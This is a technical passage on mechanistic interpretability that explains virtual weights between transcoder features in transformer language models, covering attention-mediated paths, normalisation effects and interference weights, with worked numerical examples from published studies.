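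A second target reads the other coordinate, so its virtual weight from this source is zero. Its pre-activation still falls from 0.8 to 0.55 when the source doubles, because the larger source makes everything else in the stream smaller after normalization. This influence goes through none of the three kinds of path.

One feature usually accounts for far less of a real residual stream than in this example, but experiments that change many features at once, or multiply them by large factors, are more prone to error. Ameisen and colleagues found that their local replacement models predicted the direction of the resulting changes better than their size. They suspect this is because the models hold the normalization denominators fixed.

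Dunefsky and colleagues leave normalisation out of their main formula and handle it in an appendix. They treat LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate on each input from the vector's length before and after normalisation, and they cite earlier work as evidence that this is reasonable. They say to multiply the feature vector by the ratio of the length before to the length after. Read literally, this ratio is inverted. If normalisation shrinks a vector from length 20 to length 2, the ratio is 10, but the contribution has to be divided by 10. Either way, the constant comes from running the model on a text, so it belongs with the activation in the input-dependent part of the formula.

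### Parallel attention and MLP layers

Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer. The dot product for a virtual weight is the same, but fewer heads come between the two features. If the target is in the layer right after the source's, no head can carry the source's output to it, so the residual-direct contribution is the whole direct contribution.

In GPT-2, the attention heads in the target's layer run before its MLP, so even features in adjacent layers can have attention-direct paths between them. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so it has one fewer layer of heads between source and target. For example, between a source in layer 2 and a target in layer 5, Pythia has two layers of heads (3 and 4) and GPT-2 has three (3, 4 and 5).

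### Normalisation after the MLP

Some models, including Gemma 2, also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. If the transcoder learned to predict the output after normalisation, its decoder vectors are what the stream receives, and the formula for the virtual weight is unchanged. If it learned to predict the output before normalisation, the normalisation still multiplies each decoder vector by a set of gains, which can be folded into the formula, and divides it by a denominator, which can't be.

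For a single-layer transcoder, this only adds one more text-dependent divisor to the contribution. The virtual weight keeps its sign, and the relative weights of features in the same source layer don't change. The relative weights of features in different source layers vary with the text, because each layer has its own divisor.

A cross-layer transcoder has a worse problem, as one virtual weight adds up decoder vectors for several layers. In the earlier example, the dot products for layers 2, 3 and 4 were 0.8, 0.5 and $-0.9$. Denominators of 2 in all three layers give a total of

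$$\frac{0.8}{2} + \frac{0.5}{2} - \frac{0.9}{2} = 0.2$$

If the denominator in layer 4 is 1 on another text, the total is $0.4 + 0.25 - 0.9 = -0.25$. The connection changes from exciting to inhibiting, so the fixed numbers, one per layer, cannot be combined into a single virtual weight.

The image generators that Mazur and colleagues study have a milder version of this complication. A vector called a *gate* scales each dimension of an MLP's output separately. The gate depends on the prompt and the generation step, but it is the same at every position and doesn't depend on the MLP's output. A researcher can therefore fold it into the decoder vectors, but has to do so again for each prompt and step.

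### Transcoders with a skip connection

The transcoder itself can also add paths. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* gives the output of a skip transcoder, with its added matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$, as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If such transcoders replace the MLPs, every layer between source and target reads the source's vector, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. No feature and no attention head takes part. With one layer in between, and leaving normalisation aside, the target receives two fixed terms per unit of source activation:

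$$e_t \cdot d_s + e_t \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_s$$

Each intermediate layer multiplies the source's vector by $I + W_{\text{skip}}$, so the number of fixed paths doubles with each one. For a source in layer 2 and a target in layer 5, there are four paths, since the vector can bypass both intermediate layers or pass through the skip matrix of layer 3, layer 4, or both. The skip matrices of the source's and target's own layers don't contribute, because the source layer's matrix reads the residual stream before the source writes to it, and the target layer's matrix writes after the target has read.

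Whether to count these terms as part of the virtual weight is a matter of definition, but the plain decoder–encoder product no longer captures everything that reaches the target without passing through heads or other features. Each skip matrix also reads a normalised stream, so although the matrices are fixed, the size of a skip term relative to the direct term depends on the normalisation denominator. If the direct term is 1.5 and the skip term is 0.6 before normalisation, the total is 2.1 when the intermediate denominator is 1 and 1.8 when it is 2.

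*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* did not test skip transcoders on circuits, but predicted that the linear term would not hinder gradient-based methods. Those methods compute a Jacobian for each text, which can include the skip matrices and their denominators. Someone working from the weights alone must choose which fixed paths to multiply out.

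## Connections that pass through attention heads

The residual-direct virtual weight leaves out every connection between tokens, because those all go through attention heads. Each route through the heads has its own fixed product. On a given text, the source feature's activation and the attention pattern scale that product.

### Multiplying through one head

Suppose a source $s$ is active at position $j$, a target $t$ reads the stream at position $i$, and a head $h$ between them attends from $i$ to $j$ with weight $A^{h}_{ij}$. Leaving normalisation aside, the target receives

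$$a_s\, A^{h}_{ij}\, w^{h}_{s \to t}, \qquad w^{h}_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_s$$

The number $w^{h}_{s \to t}$ is a *head-mediated virtual weight*. It is the same for every text because it is computed only from the weights of the model and the transcoders.

In the earlier example, a head turned source A's decoder vector into $(-1, 0, 2)$. The dot product of this vector with target T's encoder vector is $-2$, so the weight from A to T through this head is $-2$, although their residual-direct weight is 1.5. Suppose A has an activation of 4 on a surname, and the head attends from the following comma to the surname with weight 0.7. A then contributes $4 \times 0.7 \times (-2) = -5.6$ to T at the comma. If the attention weight were 0.05, A would contribute $-0.4$.

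If A is active at several earlier tokens, the head adds up $-2$ times A's activation at each of them, weighted by attention. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the total's magnitude can't exceed 2 times A's highest activation, however many tokens A is active at.

Dunefsky and colleagues compute these weights by multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of the head's matrix. The result, $(W_O^{h} W_V^{h})^{\top} e_t$, which they call a *pullback*, works like an encoder vector at the head's input. Its dot products with decoder vectors are the weights from earlier features, and its dot products with token embeddings show which tokens would help activate the target through that head. Their equation requires the head to be in an earlier layer than the target. This is too strict for GPT-2, where the heads in the target's own layer run before its MLP, and their case studies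 do trace layer 8 features back through layer 8 heads.

With a cross-layer transcoder, the head's layer decides which decoder vectors count. A head in layer $m$ can read only what the source has written by then, so the weight is

$$w^{h}_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h} \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{m-1} d_s^{\ell}$$

For a source in layer 2, a target in layer 5 and a head in layer 4, the sum includes the source's decoder vectors for layers 2 and 3. It excludes the vector for layer 4, which is added after the head has read from the stream. That vector can still reach the target directly or through a layer 5 head.

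### Counting the head sequences

A source's output can also go through several heads in turn. In GPT-2 small, there are three layers of heads between a layer 2 feature and a layer 5 feature. At each layer, the output can go through one of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ paths, one of which uses no head.

The number of paths also depends on how far apart the two tokens are, because a sequence of two or three heads can stop at any of the positions in between:

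| Heads used | Head sequences | Paths within one token | Paths from ten tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Two | 432 | 432 | 4,752 |
| Three | 1,728 | 1,728 | 114,048 |
| Total | 2,197 | 2,197 | 118,836 |

A connection through two heads in sequence has the fixed weight $e_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} d_s$, whatever the intermediate position. Multiplying the two heads' attention weights at each intermediate position and summing over positions gives a single entry of $A^2 A^1$. This is the virtual attention head of the 2021 framework, with a feature at each end.

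Even so, a complete table would be enormous. With 24,576 features per layer, the 2,197 sequences between layers 2 and 5 have about 1.3 trillion weights, and all pairs of layers together have more than $10^{21}$. A researcher can compute single entries or rows as needed instead of storing them all.

A more serious problem is that a head-mediated weight measures what a head would pass on if it attended to the source, but not when it does so. A weight can be very large and never matter because the head attends elsewhere whenever the source is active. Ameisen and colleagues consider computing the weights for every individual head, but object that this would be useful only with an account of what determines where heads attend, and that it would leave out sequences of heads. Multiplying out the longer sequences addresses the second objection but not the first.

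### The greater-than study

Head-mediated weights can still be informative when a researcher knows which head matters. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that the layer 10 MLP is important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues traced a single prompt with their transcoders and found high attributions for layer 10 features that received input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9.

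They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and picked out the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. For these features, they calculated the fixed weights from layer 0 features through that one head:

$$\left(e^{\text{layer 10}}\right)^{\top} W_{OV}^{\text{layer 9, head 1}}\; d^{\text{layer 0}}$$

The layer 0 features with the largest weights had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, as did those with the largest attributions on the prompts. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the fixed weights matched the task, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers and the formula doesn't restrict the search to them.

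They also tested whether the weights distinguish one number from another. For each layer 10 feature, they scored every YY token by how strongly it activates the ten layer 0 features with the largest weights, summing the activations in proportion to those weights. They then compared the scores with the feature's direct effect on the model's output for every possible YY. For the three features that varied most, the scores were highest for numbers where the feature raises later years and lowers earlier ones. For example, a feature with high scores around 40 would promote years after about 40.

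This is good evidence that the fixed weights through head 1 describe a real connection, with some reservations. The researchers did not find the circuit from the weights alone, because they used activations to choose the head and the layer 10 features. The score for each number is also only a rough guide to its contribution, since it is calculated by multiplying straight through the layer 0 features as if they had no threshold. Finally, the weights leave out where the head attends, but this hardly needs explaining here because the 100 prompts differ only in one number, so the head probably attends to much the same place in all of them.

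To see how much the features matter, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ features in layer 10 that varied most, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons. For $k$ below 24, performance was better with the features than with the neurons. The 24th feature raised all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. The full transcoder did not match the original model on this task.

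The same method was less reliable in the blind studies of GPT-2 small, where the researchers had no particular task in mind. Pulling back through a head helped find the "In" of "said in an interview". But in the failed study of feature 479, pulling back through two heads in sequence led to layer 0 features for "spree" and "havoc", for "amounts" and for "massive", which the researchers found inconclusive. They also found that pullbacks through attention tended to be harder to interpret. One reason may be that each head in GPT-2 small compresses the 768-dimensional stream into 64 dimensions. Random directions overlap about three and a half times as much in 64 dimensions as in 768, so more unrelated features will appear connected.

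### A newline feature with two position inputs

Leaving out the heads can also make the direct weights misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and no normalisation, and fitted a transcoder to its MLP. No head can feed into another in this model, so they could write out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. More than four fifths of these weights, which number about 331 million, involve a head.

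One transcoder feature is strongly active only on newlines, with much weaker activations on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 highest activations are all in blocks of repeated declarations in code. But its largest positive direct weights from the embeddings come from positions in the text, as if the feature fired at certain distances from the start. The direct weight from the newline token is positive but weak, and does not stand out from many others.

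Position information also reaches the feature through the attention heads, which copy the position embeddings of the tokens they attend to. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts, including 120 random ones. When the direct input from position rose by 1, the input through attention fell by about 1 (fitted slope $-0.993$, $r^2 = 0.912$). The sum of the two inputs is close to constant, and even at its highest it is about 30 per cent of the input required for the feature to fire. The largest direct weights therefore have almost no effect on when the feature is active.

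The only remaining input through attention comes from the tokens themselves. In code, newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar earlier tokens, such as "public" and ");", and the feature receives about the same input from these at newlines as at other whitespace. But the other whitespace tokens have the most negative direct weights, so they need much more input through attention to reach the threshold. The input through the heads indicates that the text is the right kind of code, and the direct weights keep the feature off at tokens other than newlines. Turner and colleagues found this by ranking the weights by their measured effect on the model's output. The newline weight and the negative whitespace weights ranked near the top.

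The paper presents this feature as a worked example, so it doesn't establish how common such cancellations are. But the example shows that a table of residual-direct weights can suggest the wrong explanation for a feature even when every weight in it is exact.

### Weights on pairs of features

The output–value products take the attention pattern as given, so they leave out how it forms, which is the main step for some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the model correctly answers "B" for 1945. The attribution graph links the answer to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but it does not show how the model chose B over the other options. The researchers found three further features active on correct answers and confirmed by intervention that they play a crucial role, but could only conjecture how these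 features direct the attention.

A head's query–key score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on the streams at both positions. Since each stream is a sum, multiplying out the score gives a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{s,\,u} a_s(i)\, a_u(j)\, q^{h}_{su} + \dots, \qquad q^{h}_{su} = \frac{d_s^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_u}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $a_s(i)$ is the activation of feature $s$ at the position that receives information, $a_u(j)$ is the activation of feature $u$ at the position that might supply it, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in which the head compares the two positions. The omitted terms involve biases and, for transcoder features, embeddings, earlier heads and reconstruction errors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this sum for SAE features, approximating the normalisation.

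The number $q^{h}_{su}$ is a fixed weight on a *pair* of features, neither of which is the target. It measures how much the two together raise or lower the head's attention score. If the pair has a weight of 0.5 and activations of 2 and 3, it adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. Doubling both activations raises this contribution to 12. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing.

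How much this raises the attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions. If there is only one other position and both would otherwise have a score of 0, the extra 3 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.95. If the other position instead has a score of 6, the extra 3 raises the weight from 0.002 to only 0.05.

To find the effect on a target, a researcher also has to know what the head copies from each position. Let $u_j$ be the amount that the head would add to the target's pre-activation if it attended only to position $j$, and let $\bar{u}$ be the amount it actually adds. From the derivation by Turner and colleagues, a pair that contributes $z$ to the score for position $j$ is responsible for

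$$\frac{1-r}{r}\left(u_j - \bar{u}\right), \qquad r = 1 - A_{ij}\left(1 - e^{-z}\right)$$

In an example with one other position, which has a score of 0, the head would add 2 to the target if it attended only to the first position and $-1$ if it attended only to the other. With the pair, it adds 1.86. Without the pair, it divides its attention evenly and adds 0.5, so the pair accounts for 1.36. If both positions would supply 2, the pair would make no difference to the target, even though it moves almost half of the attention.

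The pair weight and the output–value products behind $u_j$ are fixed, but the influence of $s$ or $u$ on the target through attention scores also depends on everything else that competes for the head's attention, so no single fixed number describes it.

The number of feature pairs is also a practical difficulty, which Ameisen and colleagues call a quadratic explosion. Their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, so two tokens have 7,744 active pairs. A 20-token text has 210 combinations of positions, which gives about 1.6 million pairs for each head.

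Work on feature pairs predates the recent attribution graphs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders and output–value matrices to build a graph that is exactly linear for a given input. It also identified features that helped form an important attention pattern. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs, which addresses the gap seen in the multiple-choice example. The pair weights behind these explanations are still fixed, while each graph describes one prompt.

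*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few low-dimensional subspaces that people can interpret. A high score arises when features of the query and the key align within one of these subspaces. Sharing subspaces across feature pairs gives a smaller description than a separate weight for each pair. The method finds the subspaces from covariances, which are statistics over examples, so the result depends on the choice of examples as well as on the model's weights.

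### Replacing the heads with sparse ones

All these methods keep the model's original heads. Like neurons, heads may be poor units of analysis, because a behaviour may be spread over several heads and one head may take part in many behaviours. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this *attention superposition* and proposes a sparse replacement for the attention layer, called Lorsa. Lorsa has thousands of heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at once. The trained heads include cleaner versions of known types, such as induction heads, and a family of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that each do one arithmetic operation.

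Heads of this kind would simplify the fixed weights. The output–value matrix of an ordinary head mixes many dimensions. A head with one output direction $o$ reads each position along a single vector $v$, so its output–value matrix is $o\,v^{\top}$ and the head-mediated weight splits in two:

$$e_t^{\top}\, o\, v^{\top} d_s = \left(e_t \cdot o\right)\left(v \cdot d_s\right)$$

The first factor is the virtual weight from the head to the target feature, and the second is the virtual weight from the source feature to the head. This makes the head a unit like a transcoder feature, with incoming and outgoing connections that a researcher can inspect separately. For $F$ source features, $F$ target features and $H$ heads, there are $2FH$ such connections, compared with $F^2 H$ feature-to-feature weights through individual heads.

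Because only some heads are active on a given text, the source's output passes through the head only on texts where that head is active. The attention pattern still scales the contribution, and that pattern still depends on pairs of features at two positions.

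## A large virtual weight and an actual influence

A source feature can have a large virtual weight to a target feature even if it never affects the target. The weight is the source's contribution per unit of its activation, but the source may be active only on texts where the target is far below its threshold.

### Four quantities for one connection

Suppose that a source feature for Korean text has a virtual weight of 3 to a later feature for closing brackets in Python code, and that the two are never active at the same token. The target has a threshold of 2. At two typical tokens, the numbers might be:

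| | Korean token | Python token |
|---|---|---|
| Source's activation | 2 | 0 |
| Attribution | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution of everything else | −9 | 7 |
| Target's pre-activation | −3 | 7 |
| Target's activation | 0 | 7 |
| Target's activation without the connection | 0 | 7 |

The *virtual weight* is 3 at both tokens, while the *attribution* is 6 at the Korean token and 0 at the Python token.

The *average attribution* over a dataset depends on which tokens count. If the source has this activation at 1 per cent of tokens, the average is 0.06 over all tokens, but zero if contributions count only when the target is active.

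The *effect of removing the connection* is the change in the target's activation when this one weight is set to zero and the source's other connections are left alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that no single parameter of the model corresponds to a virtual weight, so researchers instead subtract the connection's contribution from the target's input. In the example, doing this doesn't change the target's activation at either token.

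The same is true of any positive weight between features that are never active together. The source contributes nothing when it is inactive, so there is nothing to subtract. When it is active, the target is already off, and subtracting a positive contribution only moves the target further below its threshold.

Negative weights are different because they can keep the target from firing. Suppose the weight is −3 and everything else contributes 4 at the Korean token. The source contributes −6, so the target's pre-activation is −2 and it is off. Without the connection, the pre-activation would be 4 and the target would fire. The average attribution over tokens where the target is active is still zero, even though the connection is why the two features never fire together.

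Even when both features are active, the attribution may differ from the effect of removal, because the contribution may be what lifts the target over its threshold. Turner and colleagues therefore compute the change in the target's activation as

$$\Delta a_t = \phi(h_t) - \phi\!\left(h_t - a_s\, w_{s \to t}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is JumpReLU. With a threshold of 2 and an attribution of 3, a target with a pre-activation of 10 falls to 7, so the effect equals the attribution. A target with a pre-activation of 4 would fall to 1, which is below the threshold, so its activation drops by 4. One with a pre-activation of 2.5 loses only 2.5, because an activation can't go below zero.

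### Why such weights are to be expected

The Korean–Python weight is an example of an *interference weight*, a virtual weight that is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour and arises because many features share a low-dimensional residual stream. The virtual weights between two layers form the table

$$V = W_{\text{enc}}\, W_{\text{dec}}$$

with one row for each target and one column for each source. Every entry is a dot product of two vectors of length $d$, the width of the residual stream, so the table has *rank* at most $d$. This means that some set of $d$ or fewer rows is enough to build all the others as weighted sums. The limit also holds for a cross-layer transcoder, where the sum of each source's decoder vectors takes the place of its single decoder vector.

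For two layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each and a residual stream of width 768, the table of virtual weights has 604 million entries. Its rank is at most 768, so it has only about 37 million degrees of freedom ($2Fd - d^2$ for $F$ features per layer and stream width $d$), or one for every 16 entries. Training therefore can't set the entries independently.

Suppose the ideal table for some computation connected each source to its own target and had zeros everywhere else. That table would have rank 24,576, so the stream can't carry it exactly. An approximation can keep up to 768 of the connections and drop the rest, or it can keep more and accept nonzero entries where some of the zeros should be.

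The same difficulty arises in the small network that stored five quantities in two dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets networks of this kind as sets of connections in which each input should activate its own output. If five unit vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The dot products of 1 are the useful connections, and the rest are interference.

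With a threshold of 0.4, a single active input activates only its own output. But if the two inputs on either side of a third are both active, the third input's output receives 0.62 and fires wrongly, while the two correct outputs each receive 0.19 and stay off. These errors are tolerable if they are rare.

Overlaps also arise by chance. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/16 in 256 dimensions and about 1/28 in 768. But in a table of 604 million random pairs in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.2, nearly six times the typical size, and could exceed the weight of a modest but useful connection.

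Trained features aren't random, but training does little to reduce the overlap between features that never occur together. In one experiment, Olah and colleagues gave a toy network two sets of 100 features and activated features from only one set in each example. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

### Telling interference from useful weights

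Olah and colleagues found that researchers can exclude interference weights by ignoring small weights in some toy networks, where the useful weights are larger. This doesn't work in a toy network that has to reproduce a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, because the useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size. They also appeared to overlap in an earlier study of a real one-layer language model.

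Their note considers two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between an observed weight and the corresponding weight in an ideal network that doesn't have to compress its features, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. The second classifies each weight as a whole, by whether removing it would make the model's predictions worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the second definition.

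Another possible sign of interference is that the weight differs between training runs. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but an interference weight in one copy was unrelated to its counterpart in the other. The same comparison in a language model would require a second model and a way to match its features with those of the first.

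These findings are preliminary, but interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits for all inputs at once. Avoiding them was a large part of the motivation for attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt contains only features that are active on it, so the Korean–Python connection would never appear.

### Joint activity in the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights connect it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Not seeing a relation is weak evidence that none exists, so the team also checked whether connected features are ever active together.

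They sampled 1,000 features, with equal numbers from each layer, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in the pruned attribution graphs for those prompts. They then computed all the virtual weights into and out of the sampled features, and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. They called a weight *unused* if its two features were never active together.

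Most of the weights were small, and the smallest were very often unused. In many of the size ranges they plotted, fewer than 10 per cent of the weights joined features that were ever active together. Many of the very largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused, though the researchers don't give an exact share. (Turner and colleagues later attribute the finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix concerns the 18-layer model.)

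Joint activity is rare in any case. In the largest transcoder for this model, about 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, so a typical feature is active on about one token in 114,000. If two such features fired independently, they would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens, and only about one pair in 86 would be active together in a sample of 150 million. It is therefore unsurprising that most small weights are unused. The large positive weights are better evidence of interference, because a positive weight can affect its target only if both features are active at the same token.

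Ameisen and colleagues still call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The sample may have missed the few tokens on which a connection is important, especially for features that respond to rare subjects. The 1,000 features also came from a single domain, so they may not represent the whole transcoder.

Large negative weights were also often unused, but this is much harder to interpret. A strong negative weight may keep the target off whenever the source is active, as in the second version of the Korean–Python example. The connection would then be the reason the two features are never active together, and counting joint activity can't distinguish it from a connection that does nothing.

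### Measured effects in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues removed individual weights from a model to find out which ones matter to its predictions. They used the one-layer transformer with the newline feature, which is small enough to test this way and which they trained on English text and code. It has a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and it takes texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Its transcoder has 4,096 features.

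Because the model has no normalisation, they could rewrite it exactly as six families of virtual weights, plus an error term for the transcoder. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are the logits of the 4,096 possible next tokens:

| Family | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to logits, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
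| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores, for four heads | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, so there are more than 100 virtual weights per parameter. Every weight in the table passes through a low-dimensional space, so the entries in any one family cannot all be independent.

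The researchers scored the weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much its removal would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a weight $w$ to the logit of a particular token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[ s^2\, p\,(1-p) \right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source (1 for an input token that is present) and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. If $p$ is close to zero whenever the source is active, even a large weight has little effect. For example, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 is about a thousand times less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2.

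A weight's *helpfulness* is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when someone removes the weight. If the loss falls, the weight is harmful. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger can take a lot of text. Measuring helpfulness takes little compute for weights to the logits but a lot for the others, and the researchers measured it only for samples of weights.

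#### From "IN" to "utions"

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage, because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

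Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and raises "E" to second place. "T", which follows "IN" even more often, is first. The other top entries are also plausible endings in capital letters. Effectiveness separates the weights much more sharply than size does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

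This example is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models. The source and target are both ordinary tokens, so the result doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

#### When the largest weights are useful

Sorting weights by size works well for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list.

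Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Most of these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Effectiveness was also a better guide than size for the newline feature.

In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones as consistently.

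#### Removing the ineffective weights

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 *nats* (the unit when using natural logarithms) per token, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
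| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. But even with 85 per cent of the weights removed, about 50 million are left, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1 per cent would bring the number close to the original model's parameter count, but the model then performs much worse.

A better measure of importance might not reduce the number of weights needed much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half (47.6 per cent) were helpful on average, although many of their effects were tiny. The researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. The researchers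 suspect that the remedy is to find better units than these tokens and features, so that fewer connections are needed.

#### What carries over to deeper models

A one-layer model has no virtual weights between features, because no later MLP reads what the features write. The study therefore applies to feature-to-feature weights only by analogy. Interference should arise in the same way, since feature-to-feature weights also pass through a narrow residual stream that many features share. The closest counterparts in the study are the weights from tokens to features, whose targets have thresholds, and the weights from features to logits, whose sources are transcoder features.

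The percentages may not hold for other models. In a deeper model, a feature can influence the output through many later features and heads, so a small change in one target might grow or disappear before it reaches the output. The trained model was also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

### Reducing the interference

Scoring every weight by its effect on the output, as in the one-layer model, requires a lot of computation, and Turner and colleagues say their measures don't scale well to frontier models. Methods that need less computation either examine only selected weights or train the transcoder to have fewer connections.

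#### Restricting the table to one domain

Studying only features that are active on one kind of task excludes pairs like the Korean–Python one. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping features active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 prominent features.

Plotting each feature's activation for every pair of numbers showed what the feature does. Some features respond to one of the numbers, for example when it ends in 6. These connect to *lookup-table features*, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup-table features connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. Other features handle the approximate size of the numbers and of the sum. Most of the connections in the restricted table made sense given what the features do.

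The intermediate features are needed because pre-activations are linear. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is the sum of a separate contribution from each of the two numbers, plus a constant. Then its pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same total as those on 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that responds only to sums of 5 therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers, and needs something like a lookup-table feature before it.

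The result of this approach applies only to addition. A feature that takes part in addition may have important connections on other texts, and the restricted table omits them. The choice of features also depends on activations, so the description no longer comes from the weights alone. Some interference may remain, because two features can both be active on additions without ever being active on the same addition.

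#### Weighting by joint activity

Another approach is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Ameisen and colleagues define the *expected residual attribution* (ERA) and a *target-weighted* version (TWERA):

$$\text{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] w_{s \to t}, \qquad \text{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\!\left[a_t\, a_s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[a_t\right]}\, w_{s \to t}$$

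ERA is the average attribution, counting contributions to an inactive target as zero. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret. Both are zero for two features that are never active together.

Sorting by TWERA made many more of the game-name feature's connections interpretable and kept the ones that already made sense. But it gave high values to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. For example, a weight of 0.01 with an activity factor of 5 has a TWERA of 0.05, while a weight of 3 with a factor of 0.001 has a TWERA of only 0.003. In such cases, the ranking mostly reflects which features occur together, which may have little to do with the direct connection between them.

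Both measures also miss inhibition that keeps the target off, and they cover only the residual-direct path. They depend on the dataset too, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method.

#### Training for sparse connections

The third option is to train transcoders with fewer connections. The sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders for Pythia-70M do this with a learned mask that is the same for every text. If the mask removes the connection between two features, neither contributes directly to the other, so researchers don't have to decide afterwards which large weights to ignore. The remaining weights can be negative, so the method can represent inhibition.

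The author examined the features of one version, which had a median of about 100 connections per feature. Both the features and their connections often made sense. However, reconstruction was less accurate with fewer connections, and many features stopped activating altogether during training. The author also doubted that the connections were much more informative than the largest virtual weights in ordinary sparse dictionaries, but had not compared them.

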